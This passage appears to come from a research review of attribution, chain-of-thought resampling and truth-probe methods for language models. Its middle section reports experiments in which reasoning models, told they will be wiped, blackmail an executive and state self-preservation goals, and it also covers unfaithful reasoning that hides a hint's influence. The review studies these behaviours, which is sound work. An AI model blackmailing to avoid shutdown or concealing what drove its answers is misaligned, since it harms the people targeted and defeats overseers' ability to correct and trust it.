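The model does not write a new answer in any of the three settings. Nguyen notes that regenerating the answer after changing the prompt would address a different question. The two procedures measure different kinds of effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studies components inside language models, defines a direct effect as the change in output when one part changes and all others are held constant. A total effect also includes changes in output that occur because the other parts respond. In generated text, changing the prompt can change the model's earlier tokens, and the part of the effect that passes through those tokens is the mediated effect.

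Suppose that adding a word to a prompt raises the probability that the model's first token is X from 0.1 to 0.9. The second token is Y with probability 0.95 after X and 0.05 after anything else, whether or not the word is in the prompt. If a researcher keeps X in place and scores Y with and without the word, the probability is 0.95 both times, so the word's effect on Y is 0. If the model generates both tokens afresh, the probability of Y is

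with the word: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86,

without the word: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The total effect is 0.72, and all of it passes through the first token. Re-scoring can even give the wrong sign. If the word also lowered the probability of Y after X from 0.95 to 0.85, its total effect would still be +0.63, but re-scoring with X in place would give −0.10.

The prompt-conditioned setting therefore only partly fixes the self-attribution fallacy. It assigns all the credit to the prompt, but still gives none to the word in the example. Similarly, a passage in the source document may lead a model to start a sentence about some event, and that start may then lead it to write a date. If the researcher fixes the start of the sentence, the result omits the passage's influence on the date.

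An answer the model wrote becomes off-policy once the researcher changes the prompt. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked text over several steps. It uses the model's own outputs as targets so that attribution reflects "actual model behavior", but it keeps those outputs fixed while masking the prompt.

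Re-scoring holds only the words of the response fixed. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's internal representations of the response can still change when the prompt does. A direct effect measured this way therefore includes any influence the prompt has through activations at earlier positions, and omits only its influence through the choice of words.

Re-scoring the whole answer does detect the word's influence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of a fixed response's probability with the token divided by its probability without the token. For the answer XY, this is log[(0.9 × 0.95)/(0.1 × 0.95)] = log 9, or about 2.2 nats. All of it comes from X, because Y's probability is 0.95 in both cases.

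The inverse of the same ratio is an importance weight, so in principle one can estimate the result of regeneration from stored answers. Among answers that the model wrote with the word in the prompt, those that start with X get a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and all others get 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted frequency of Y is 0.855 × 1/9 + 0.005 × 9 = 0.14, which matches the result of regenerating without the word. As with other uses of importance weights, this is practical only for short answers.

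### Attributing a supplied answer

Toolkits also let researchers attribute text that the model did not generate. By default, Captum, an open-source library, attributes the model's most likely output. If the user supplies a target, it adds up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens and divides that score among parts of the prompt. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a prompt about the interests of a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and supplied the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The city received a score of +1.08 for "golf" and −0.88 for "hiking".

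Scores for a supplied list show how the city changes the probability of that list. The paper presents them as a way to understand why the model predicted these interests, but the model might rarely mention golf. The score for hiking is even narrower because it applies only when golf is already on the list.

Inseq, another open-source toolkit, normally generates an answer and attributes it token by token. If the user supplies an answer, Inseq skips generation and runs the model on that text instead. A separate option controls whether it can attribute tokens to earlier output. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) caution in *Inseq* that using supplied text has limitations when the text differs greatly from what the model would naturally generate.

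One of their examples shows a mediated effect in a real model. A translation model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which uses a masculine noun for "teacher" and "his" instead of "her". The English word "teacher" scored only 0.03 for the wrong pronoun, while the Dutch noun "leraar" scored 0.13. But "teacher" also had the highest score of any English word for "leraar", at 0.20, so it may have influenced the pronoun through the noun.

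Sarti and colleagues then supplied the gender-neutral noun "leerkracht", which the model had given a probability of only about 0.05. The probability of the correct pronoun, "haar", rose by 0.20. Off-policy text is the right choice for this test because the test measures how the noun affects the pronoun. Measuring how often the model mistranslates pronouns would require its own translations.

### Tracing influence through generated tokens

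Some newer methods try to recover mediated influence without generating new text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise methods that calculate the prompt's influence on each generated token and discard the influence of generated tokens on one another. Their framework, CAGE, keeps both. It applies an existing attribution method to every generated token or sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest so that the influences on each item add up to 1. These shares form a matrix A, in which each row describes the influences on one item. CAGE then adds up the direct influences, those that pass through one intermediate item, those that pass through two, and so on:

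A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because later text cannot influence earlier text.

In the two-token example, suppose the added word is the only part of the prompt with a positive influence. It then has a share of 1 in X, and X has a share of 1 in Y, so CAGE gives the word a share of 1 × 1 = 1 in Y. CAGE therefore detects an influence that the direct calculation scored as 0, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, since the share would still be 1 if the word raised the probability of X only from 0.89 to 0.90. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, so it doesn't show which parts of the prompt made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction rather than a direct account of the model's internal computation.

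One test of CAGE used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. It measured the proportion of relevant sentences whose credit was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved on the direct calculation in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. It also won all 80 deletion tests in the main results, but these tests re-score the original output, so they don't show whether CAGE can predict what a model would write after a change to the prompt.

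Adding up many weak paths can greatly change a ranking. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reasons about a picture of an officer whose cap is an important clue. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path through the model's reasoning moved it to 51st, and adding up all paths moved it to 2nd. This is one example, and the paper's wider tests also keep the response fixed.

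The same problem arises in long conversations, where an assistant often restates information that a user or tool provided much earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a full refund from travel insurance. Attribution in a single step points to the message just before the promise, which confirms the cancellation but does not mention refund eligibility. The paper's method repeats the attribution at each earlier assistant message it reaches, and traces the claim back to the health reason the customer gave.

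The researchers also tested whether it matters who wrote the conversation. In the main experiment on customer-service tasks, small open models attributed conversations written by GPT-4.1. Each small model then rewrote the assistant's messages and attributed its own version. The table gives each method's accuracy at finding links between messages as an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of correct links found. Both methods used average attention weights.

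| Attributing model | Writer of the assistant's messages | Single step | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 | 20.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 | 20.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 |

Repeated attribution is far better on both kinds of text, so a researcher who used only GPT-4.1's conversations would have chosen the right method. Scores are higher on the models' own text, but authorship may not be the reason. The comparison kept only the claims for which the rewritten conversation preserved the whole path to the source, about 300 to 400 of some 3,100, and these may have been easier. The reference links also came from other language models, with human checks on a sample.

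### Why researchers keep the output fixed

The main practical reason to keep the output fixed is that re-scoring has no sampling error. In the two-token example, one pass through the model for each version of the prompt gives the exact direct effect. Estimating the total effect requires sampling. With 100 answers for each version, the standard error is about 0.05, which is small enough for an effect of 0.72. Reducing it to 0.005 would take nearly 10,000 answers for each version, and scoring every word in a prompt would require a new set of answers for each word. Wei and colleagues avoid this sampling, and the number of passes they need grows only in proportion to the number of pieces of text. They also argue that a fixed target is appropriate when the aim is to explain the particular reasoning steps a user sees, which is not the aim of resampling.

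A fixed response also has a definite log-probability under each prompt, so researchers can divide the difference between prompts into parts. Liang and colleagues split the difference between the original and masked prompts into positive and negative contributions that add up to it exactly. Their method runs the model on both prompts and uses the slope between the two values at each step of the computation, instead of averaging gradients along a line. They tested it with the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 48 questions that require facts from several passages. When the method could select up to 30% of the text, it included every supporting fact for 46 questions, compared with 28 for FlashTrace, an earlier method that follows influence through the model's reasoning.

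When the model regenerates its answer, the researcher must also choose how to measure the difference between the old answer and the new one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several such measures with re-scoring. The researchers removed parts of news articles, then either re-scored the original summary or had the model write a new one and measured its similarity to the original. Re-scoring ranked the parts clearly differently from the similarity measures, but removing the parts that re-scoring ranked highest also changed the new summaries substantially. Re-scoring did well on all three measures used in this test, including two that compare regenerated text, and the researchers recommend it when log-probabilities are available.

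In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, more thought that one of the measures based on regenerated text explained the summaries better. The survey measured how convincing the explanations seemed rather than how accurate they were. The agreement in the removal test is better evidence that fixed targets can identify text that matters for regenerated output, but it comes from a small summarisation model. A short summary stays close to its source, so one early word has less opportunity to change what follows than it would in a long chain of reasoning.

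## Editing a chain of thought or resampling it

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A change near the start can affect thousands of later tokens. Researchers test whether a sentence matters by changing it and letting the model continue. They can write the new sentence themselves, take it from another text, or have the model write it at that point in the chain. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in a blackmail scenario and found much larger effects with the last one.

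### Early tests with edited reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or whether the reasoning is post hoc and the model would give the same answer anyway. They collected chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the chain short and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a pretrained model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

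In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When an edit to the chain of thought changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6% and chose the wrong option, 4.67%. Averaged over the positions where a mistake was inserted, mistakes changed about half the answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but only about 7% on the easier set of ARC science questions. Lanham and colleagues took a low rate of change as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

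The answer may also stay the same because the model corrected the mistake in its next sentence, in which case the reasoning did affect the answer. The chains in this study averaged only four sentences, which left little room for correction, but current reasoning models often write more than a hundred.

Cutting the chain short avoids this ambiguity but can hide the importance of early steps. If a model always performs the decisive calculation near the end, it will do badly when forced to answer at any earlier point, even just after choosing the right method. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared forced answers with full continuations on ten mathematics problems. Calculations appeared most important when measured with forced answers, while sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more with full continuations.

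### Measuring a sentence's effect by resampling

The measure that Bogdan and colleagues introduced is called counterfactual importance. For a sentence Sᵢ, they generate 100 rollouts that keep it and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes some other sentence Tᵢ. They discard rollouts in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ, judged by the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings, and compare the final answers:

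importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers with the sentence in place, p(A′) is the distribution without it, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The symbol ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

This measure can differ greatly from a correlation. Macar and colleagues also had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. Chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, yet the sentence had almost no effect on the decision, which the earlier text had already determined.

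In the main experiment, the model is an email assistant at a company. Emails in its inbox show that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 p.m. Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail for each of four reasoning models (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528) and ran 100 rollouts for each sentence in them. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

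Resampling takes a lot of compute. The mathematics chains in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, one chain of that length needs 14,400 rollouts, or about 30 million tokens if the average rollout is half as long as the chain.

### Ideas that return after removal

If a researcher removes a sentence about the affair, the model may mention the affair again three sentences later, because the emails are still in the prompt. Macar and colleagues therefore resample wherever the idea returns, until it stops returning. A sentence's resilience is the number of times its idea comes back. Early sentences may score higher just because more text follows them, which gives their ideas more chances to return.

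A stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

For example, suppose a model blackmails in 60% of rollouts when a certain sentence is in place. Of 100 rollouts without the sentence, the idea returns in 80, and the model blackmails in 48 of those. It also blackmails in 2 of the other 20. The overall rate without the sentence is 50%, which gives a counterfactual importance of only 0.02. The rate in the 20 rollouts where the idea does not return is 10%, which gives a counterfactual++ importance of 0.55.

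In the real data, counterfactual importance was similar for all types of sentence. Counterfactual++ importance was higher for sentences that formed a plan, and only about 0.001 to 0.003 for statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival". If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, and the blackmail rate were near one half, a divergence of that size would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points in the rate. Statements of self-preservation also had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four.

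The stricter measure is subject to selection bias. A model that decides against blackmail for an unrelated reason has no need to write a blackmail plan, so rollouts without a plan would include few cases of blackmail even if the planning sentences had no effect. The high score for plans may partly reflect the decision's effect on the text. The same bias would probably inflate the score for self-preservation too, which makes the near-zero result more convincing. But that result applies only to the sentences, because the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt and a model could act on them without stating a wish to survive. Macar and colleagues don't treat their finding as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs in current models.

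### Inserting a sentence in two ways

To find out whether a new thought can prevent blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of six kinds: alternatives, consequences, doubt, ethical concerns, pauses and questions. The on-policy version works as follows:

1. Take a chain that led to blackmail and find the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance.
2. Cut the chain at one of these positions and have the model write a batch of possible next sentences.
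3. Use embeddings to keep only the candidates with the intended meaning, such as doubt.
4. Let the model continue from a chosen candidate, and compare the rate of blackmail with the original rate.

In the three off-policy versions, the inserted sentence was handwritten, taken from another model's chain, or taken from a chain that the same model had written in a different context. The effects of all three clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing blackmail by up to 100% for some targets. The pattern was similar for whistleblowing and for insertions at random positions in the blackmail chains.

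Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters on either side of each inserted sentence. They recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. They repeated this analysis on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
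|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences from the other methods. But most of the difference was that it acknowledged them more often, and it changed its plan at nearly the same rate. So these local rates don't explain why one method had large effects on the outcome and the others had almost none.

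Off-policy sentences can change many plans and still have an average effect near zero if they push some chains towards blackmail and others away from it. For example, after the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about the executive's passcode and considered exploiting his affair instead. The model may also return to its first plan later in the chain, outside the 128 characters.

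In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often, and the model ignored resampled sentences most often. Resampled sentences still scored highest on average for the size of their local effect, at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the other types. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Accordingly, the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Thought Branches* limits the claim about off-policy insertions to decision-making tasks.

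### Were the inserted sentences comparable?

A model processes the same sentence in the same place identically no matter who wrote it, so any difference between the methods must come from which sentences they use and where they put them. The filter selected sentences by kind, and Macar and colleagues do not describe matching them for strength or specificity.

Their examples suggest that the resampled sentences were more specific than the handwritten ones. In one chain, the model speculates that the executive's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence that follows, "However, that's speculative," rejects that particular idea. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear almost anywhere, and in one example the model continued to discuss the keycard after it. In a fairer test, a person would read each chain and write an objection to the step just before the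 insertion.

Handwritten and resampled doubt may also appear at different positions. A researcher can insert handwritten doubt anywhere, but can resample doubt only where the model has some chance of expressing it, which may be where its plan is already unstable. The largest effects may also be partly noise if the resampled groups were small, since small groups produce extreme averages more often. In the mathematics data, the standard error for resampled sentences was three times that of the others, which suggests about a ninth as many cases if the scores varied equally.

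The sentences from the same model in another context share its vocabulary and style but were not written for the chain they are placed in. They did no better than handwritten sentences, so style alone is not enough, and the advantage of resampling probably comes from how well the sentence fits its context. Macar and colleagues also had an agent construct sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, and these were still less effective than resampled ones. Choosing text to which the model assigns high probability is one possible remedy for the entropy gap between a model's own text and other text, but it was not enough here.

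In slides for a 2026 talk on *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues suggest that the model ignores or overwrites off-policy text because the text is "not me" or "not relevant". A study of whether models notice such edits supports "not relevant" more than "not me". In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half the chains they gave to four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They warned the models that an edit was possible and asked whether one had occurred. Accuracy was usually only modestly above chance (50%), and without the warning it was at chance. The models were no better at detecting edits to their own chains than to other models' chains.

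Napa and colleagues then told the models that someone had inserted a step and asked them to find it. The models located an irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one benchmark, but they almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step. Models evidently find it easier to notice that a step is irrelevant than to notice that they didn't write it. However, as with the self-recognition tests, a model might process text differently without reporting it.

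Each handwritten edit in the blackmail experiment was a single short sentence, so the experiment does not show that handwritten text in general is a weak way to steer a model. In other steering experiments with DeepSeek-R1, inserting fixed text at random points throughout the chain of thought prevented blackmail more often than resampling until words such as "leverage" disappeared. Resampling to avoid a word is a weaker intervention than selecting a sentence that expresses doubt, because the model can describe the same plan in other words.

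### When a supplied edit is the right test

A handwritten edit is the right choice for testing how a model handles text it did not write, such as an error returned by a tool or false information inserted by an attacker. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this with nine open models on problems that all of them had solved. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each model's chain, including adding a false fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and then sampled eight continuations.

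The models usually still reached the correct answer, though the smallest model did so less often and early edits did more damage. When a paragraph about slavery interrupted a problem about a two-digit number, one model said the paragraph was unrelated and returned to the problem. About 15% of sentences in a set of unedited chains expressed doubt. This rate rose after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the answer stayed the same in these cases, it was often because the model had corrected for the edit, an explanation the early tests couldn't rule out.

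Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the chain so far, doubt fell to about 7% both in the reworded text and in what the original model wrote next, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other edit. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy. Their model was older, wrote much shorter chains, and had no special training in reasoning, so its chains may have contained little self-correction for a paraphrase to remove.

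Even one supplied word can change the results. Von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" straight after each edit on logic problems. When the edit was the start of an unrelated chain, placed a tenth of the way through, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems that a model solved in most of its continuations by about 20 percentage points. For most other edits, the gain was under 4 points. These models often write "Wait" themselves, and it fits well after an irrelevant passage. This is consistent with the view that a supplied sentence works when it suits the point at which it appears.

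### Transplanted reasoning

Macar and colleagues also used off-policy text deliberately, to study hints that influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each problem, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

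They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first sentence of the chain, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The supplied text is off-policy under the new prompt, which is useful here because the removed hint can influence the answer only through the words it led the model to write. The test therefore isolates this mediated effect.

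The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted part grew, usually gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and no single sentence has to be a lie.

The selection of chains weakens this conclusion. Every chosen chain ended in the hinted answer, so the share was bound to be high by the last sentence. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might show a similar gradual rise. "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint, which is better evidence of the hint's influence because it doesn't depend on how an unhinted model continues a selected chain.

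The blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* (2026) describes a version of the experiment with two smaller models. The 47 entries in the original data covered only 38 different questions, so the author removed the duplicates. The author also transplanted chains in which the 14B model had reached the correct answer without a hint. The table gives the share of continuations that chose the transplanted chain's answer.

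| Model that continued | Transplanted reasoning | With no transplant | With the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Hinted, wrong | 30% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Hinted, wrong | 29% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Unhinted, correct | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted, wrong | 31% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unhinted, correct | 36% | 84% |

The smaller models followed correct reasoning about as readily as hinted reasoning, so most of the rise comes from reading a chain that leads to an answer, whatever produced that chain. Qwen3-1.7B often did not follow a transplanted chain that led away from the answer it already favoured. On seven problems where it favoured the correct answer, it gave the hinted answer only about 15% of the time after reading the hinted chain. On six where it favoured the wrong answer, it gave the correct answer only about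 23% of the time after reading the correct chain.

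## Probes for truth and hallucination

Researchers also usually train probes on supplied text. A truth probe predicts whether the text the model has just processed is true. A hallucination probe predicts whether a passage contains a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the source the model should have used. The errors that matter in practice are the ones a model writes itself, but researchers often train and test truth probes on answers from a dataset.

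### How researchers build a truth probe

Most truth probes start from pairs of answers to the same question. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They ran the question and one answer through the model and recorded the activations in one layer at the last token, when the model has processed the whole answer. They did the same with an answer of the other kind, then fitted a linear classifier to the labelled activations:

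p(correct) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Both answers in a pair follow the same question, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. Cho and colleagues also kept all answers to the same question together, in either the training data or the test data. Their probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters.

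An even simpler classifier did about as well. It first reduces the activations to between two and eight dimensions, chosen to vary as closely as possible with the labels. It then compares an answer's distance from the average correct answer, d₁, with its distance from the average incorrect answer, d₂:

confidence = exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂))

An answer at distance 1 from the correct average and 2 from the incorrect one scores 0.73.

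Cho and colleagues say that training and testing with teacher forcing is standard in this field. They consider it the right way to test whether a model encodes correctness, but not a measure of how well a detector would work in use.

Researchers also use supplied statements to draw conclusions about what a model believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. The model took on the character's identity in 98% of checks. The researchers then placed claims from the character's era, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", in a user's message and scored them with a truth probe. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. They concluded that this kind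 of role-play barely changes the model's representation of truth.

This experiment applied the probe to claims in a user's message, not to the sentences the model wrote in character. Moving the claims to the assistant's turn did not significantly change the results, which is reassuring because many models process the two turns differently. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief.

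### The drop on a model's own answers

Cho and colleagues tried to test their method on answers that Qwen2-7B wrote in its own words to 300 TruthfulQA questions. The two automatic judges agreed too rarely for the researchers to report an AUC, so the researchers switched to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge that a program can grade exactly by checking the chosen letter. The classifier had an AUC of 0.957 on 242 supplied answers and 0.688 on 199 answers the model generated.

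The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.27. If a quarter of the generated answers were wrong, the standard error of the lower AUC would be about 0.04. The higher AUC may be somewhat high, since the same paper's other tests of this model on supplied CommonsenseQA answers gave AUCs of 0.89 to 0.91. Measured from those, the drop is 0.20 to 0.23, which is still as large as the effect of training the probe on a different dataset. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.68 on supplied CommonsenseQA answers.

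One likely reason is that the two sets contain different errors. The wrong options in a multiple-choice question include many that the model finds implausible, whereas the wrong answers it gives are ones it found likely. A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every question has five options, and the model's probabilities are well calibrated:

| Questions | Probability of the model's first choice | Probability of each other option | First choice correct |
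|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 0.90 | 0.025 | 90% |
| Harder half | 0.50 | 0.125 | 50% |

Suppose a probe reads only the probability the model gives to an answer from the activations. If a researcher supplies the correct answer and one random wrong answer to each question, the probe's AUC is 0.88, counting ties as half. With the same model and probe, the AUC is 0.74 if the model answers each question with its first choice. Of the supplied wrong answers, 92.5% have a probability of 0.125 or less, while every wrong answer the model chooses has a probability of at least 0.50.

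Qwen2-7B seems to rate many of the wrong answers in CommonsenseQA as implausible. When Cho and colleagues asked the model whether a supplied answer was correct, the probability it gave to "Yes" separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.925. A probe could therefore do well on these answers by detecting the model's confidence.

The label also means something different in the two tests. Supplied pairs include a right and a wrong answer to each question, so the label separates answers to the same question. When the model generates one answer per question, the label instead separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. A classifier trained on supplied pairs may not do well on generated answers, where the label depends partly on how hard each question is.

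However, probes can detect some plausible errors well. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are popular misconceptions, the model's "Yes" probability had an AUC of 0.48, while the classifier based on activations, which was trained on misconceptions of the same kind, reached 0.93. Some of the drop on CommonsenseQA may therefore come from training on one kind of error and testing on another, and training a classifier on the model's own answers might reduce it.

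### Separating authorship from the choice of answers

The same tokens in the same context produce the same activations, whether the model generated them or was given them. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, rely on this to reconstruct the activations behind a generated response by running the finished text through the model again. When the answer is a single letter, any difference in AUC must therefore come from which answers are in the test, or from differences in the prompt or format, and not from authorship itself.

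A researcher could confirm this by supplying all five options for every question, then keeping only the option that the model would choose. The AUC on those items should equal the AUC on generated answers. Repeating the test with each wrong option in turn, working up from the least likely, would show how much plausibility affects the AUC.

For longer answers, authorship could matter because the same claim can be worded in many ways. To isolate the effect of authorship, a researcher would need answers to the same questions from the model and from another source, matched in correctness, length and the probability the model gives them. If a probe still did worse on one set, that would be evidence that authorship has an effect beyond likelihood. Training a separate probe on each set would also show whether the model's own errors are harder to detect or only different from those in the supplied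 answers.

### Edited errors and natural errors

Researchers can also create supplied errors by editing text. CH-Wang and colleagues compared edited errors with natural ones in three tasks where Llama-2-13B had to rely on a source: summarising news, replying in a conversation and describing restaurants. In one natural error, the model replied that a "turkey" in bowling takes four consecutive strikes, although the source gave the number as three.

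The edited errors in summaries came from an existing dataset in which people had altered reference summaries. In the other two tasks, the source was changed instead and the reference response stayed the same. For example, a reply that called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century became an error when the new source called him one of the least well known. Probes reliably detected the kind of error they were trained on, but those trained on edited errors generalised poorly to natural ones.

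An error introduced by editing may leave traces that natural errors lack. A fluent human reply that flatly contradicts its source also contains a kind of error the model wouldn't often make. But this comparison changes both the author of the whole response and the kind of error, so it can't show which change made the probes fail.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify hallucination benchmarks along three dimensions, one of which is the origin of the errors. Errors can arise naturally in a model's output, or researchers can elicit them by arranging the conditions or construct them directly. In their view, a score describes both the detector and the benchmark, because the benchmark determines which errors the detector is tested on.

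### Probes that read another model's text

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found that a probe that worked on one model's text performed only slightly worse on text from other models, which suggests that authorship does not matter a great deal. They asked five models for long factual answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label each name, date or citation as supported or not. The labels contain some noise, since a human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

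A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B detected unsupported items in that model's own text with an AUC of 0.87. Training LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the model) as well raised this to 0.90. Each of the five models then got a probe with adapters, trained on that model's own text. When each model read text by the other four, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. Changing the training text also had little effect. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on text by Llama-3.1-8B performed within 0.02 of its usual level.

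The kind of text affected probe scores more than who wrote it. Language models wrote both the short trivia answers and the long answers, but linear probes trained only on the short ones scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

These results are compatible with the large drop on CommonsenseQA. Obeso and colleagues changed which model wrote the text, but every error in their training and test data was one that some language model had made. Models with similar training data likely assign fairly high probability to many of each other's errors. The CommonsenseQA comparison also changed the kind of error. Obeso and colleagues also show that a probe can do well on a model's own short answers if its training data includes such answers. On TriviaQA, their linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.92. The model's token entropy did slightly better, at 0.94, so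 the probe may have needed little more than a measure of uncertainty.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses activations from a separate model, the observer, instead of the model that wrote the response. The observer reads the source passages, the question and the finished response. The probe averages the observer's activations over the response in a middle layer and predicts whether the sources support the response. The researchers trained it on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth, a dataset with text from six models, and tested it on 2,700 others. Across four observers, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether any part of the response lacked support gave AUCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, though the researchers tried just one prompt.

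The headline AUCs are partly due to pooling the six models' responses. GPT-4's responses contained a hallucination 9% of the time and Mistral-7B's 56%, so a probe can raise its AUC on the combined set just by scoring Mistral's text higher than GPT-4's. For the largest observer, the AUC averaged 0.857 when computed separately for each model's responses, compared with 0.894 on the combined set. It was lowest on GPT-4's responses, at 0.811.

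To test the probe on unfamiliar writers, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained it without text from one of the six models. RAGTruth gives every model the same source passages, so the passages used to test the excluded model were still in the training data. When the researchers removed those passages too, the probe's score fell by 0.003 on average, with changes for individual writers ranging from −0.018 to +0.013. They conclude that testing on an unseen writer lowers the score by at most about 0.02. However, all six models date from 2023, and newer models may make errors that are harder to detect. The researchers also did not train a probe on the writers' own activations, so they could not measure how much is lost by using an observer model's activations instead.

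### Properties of the text and of the writer's state

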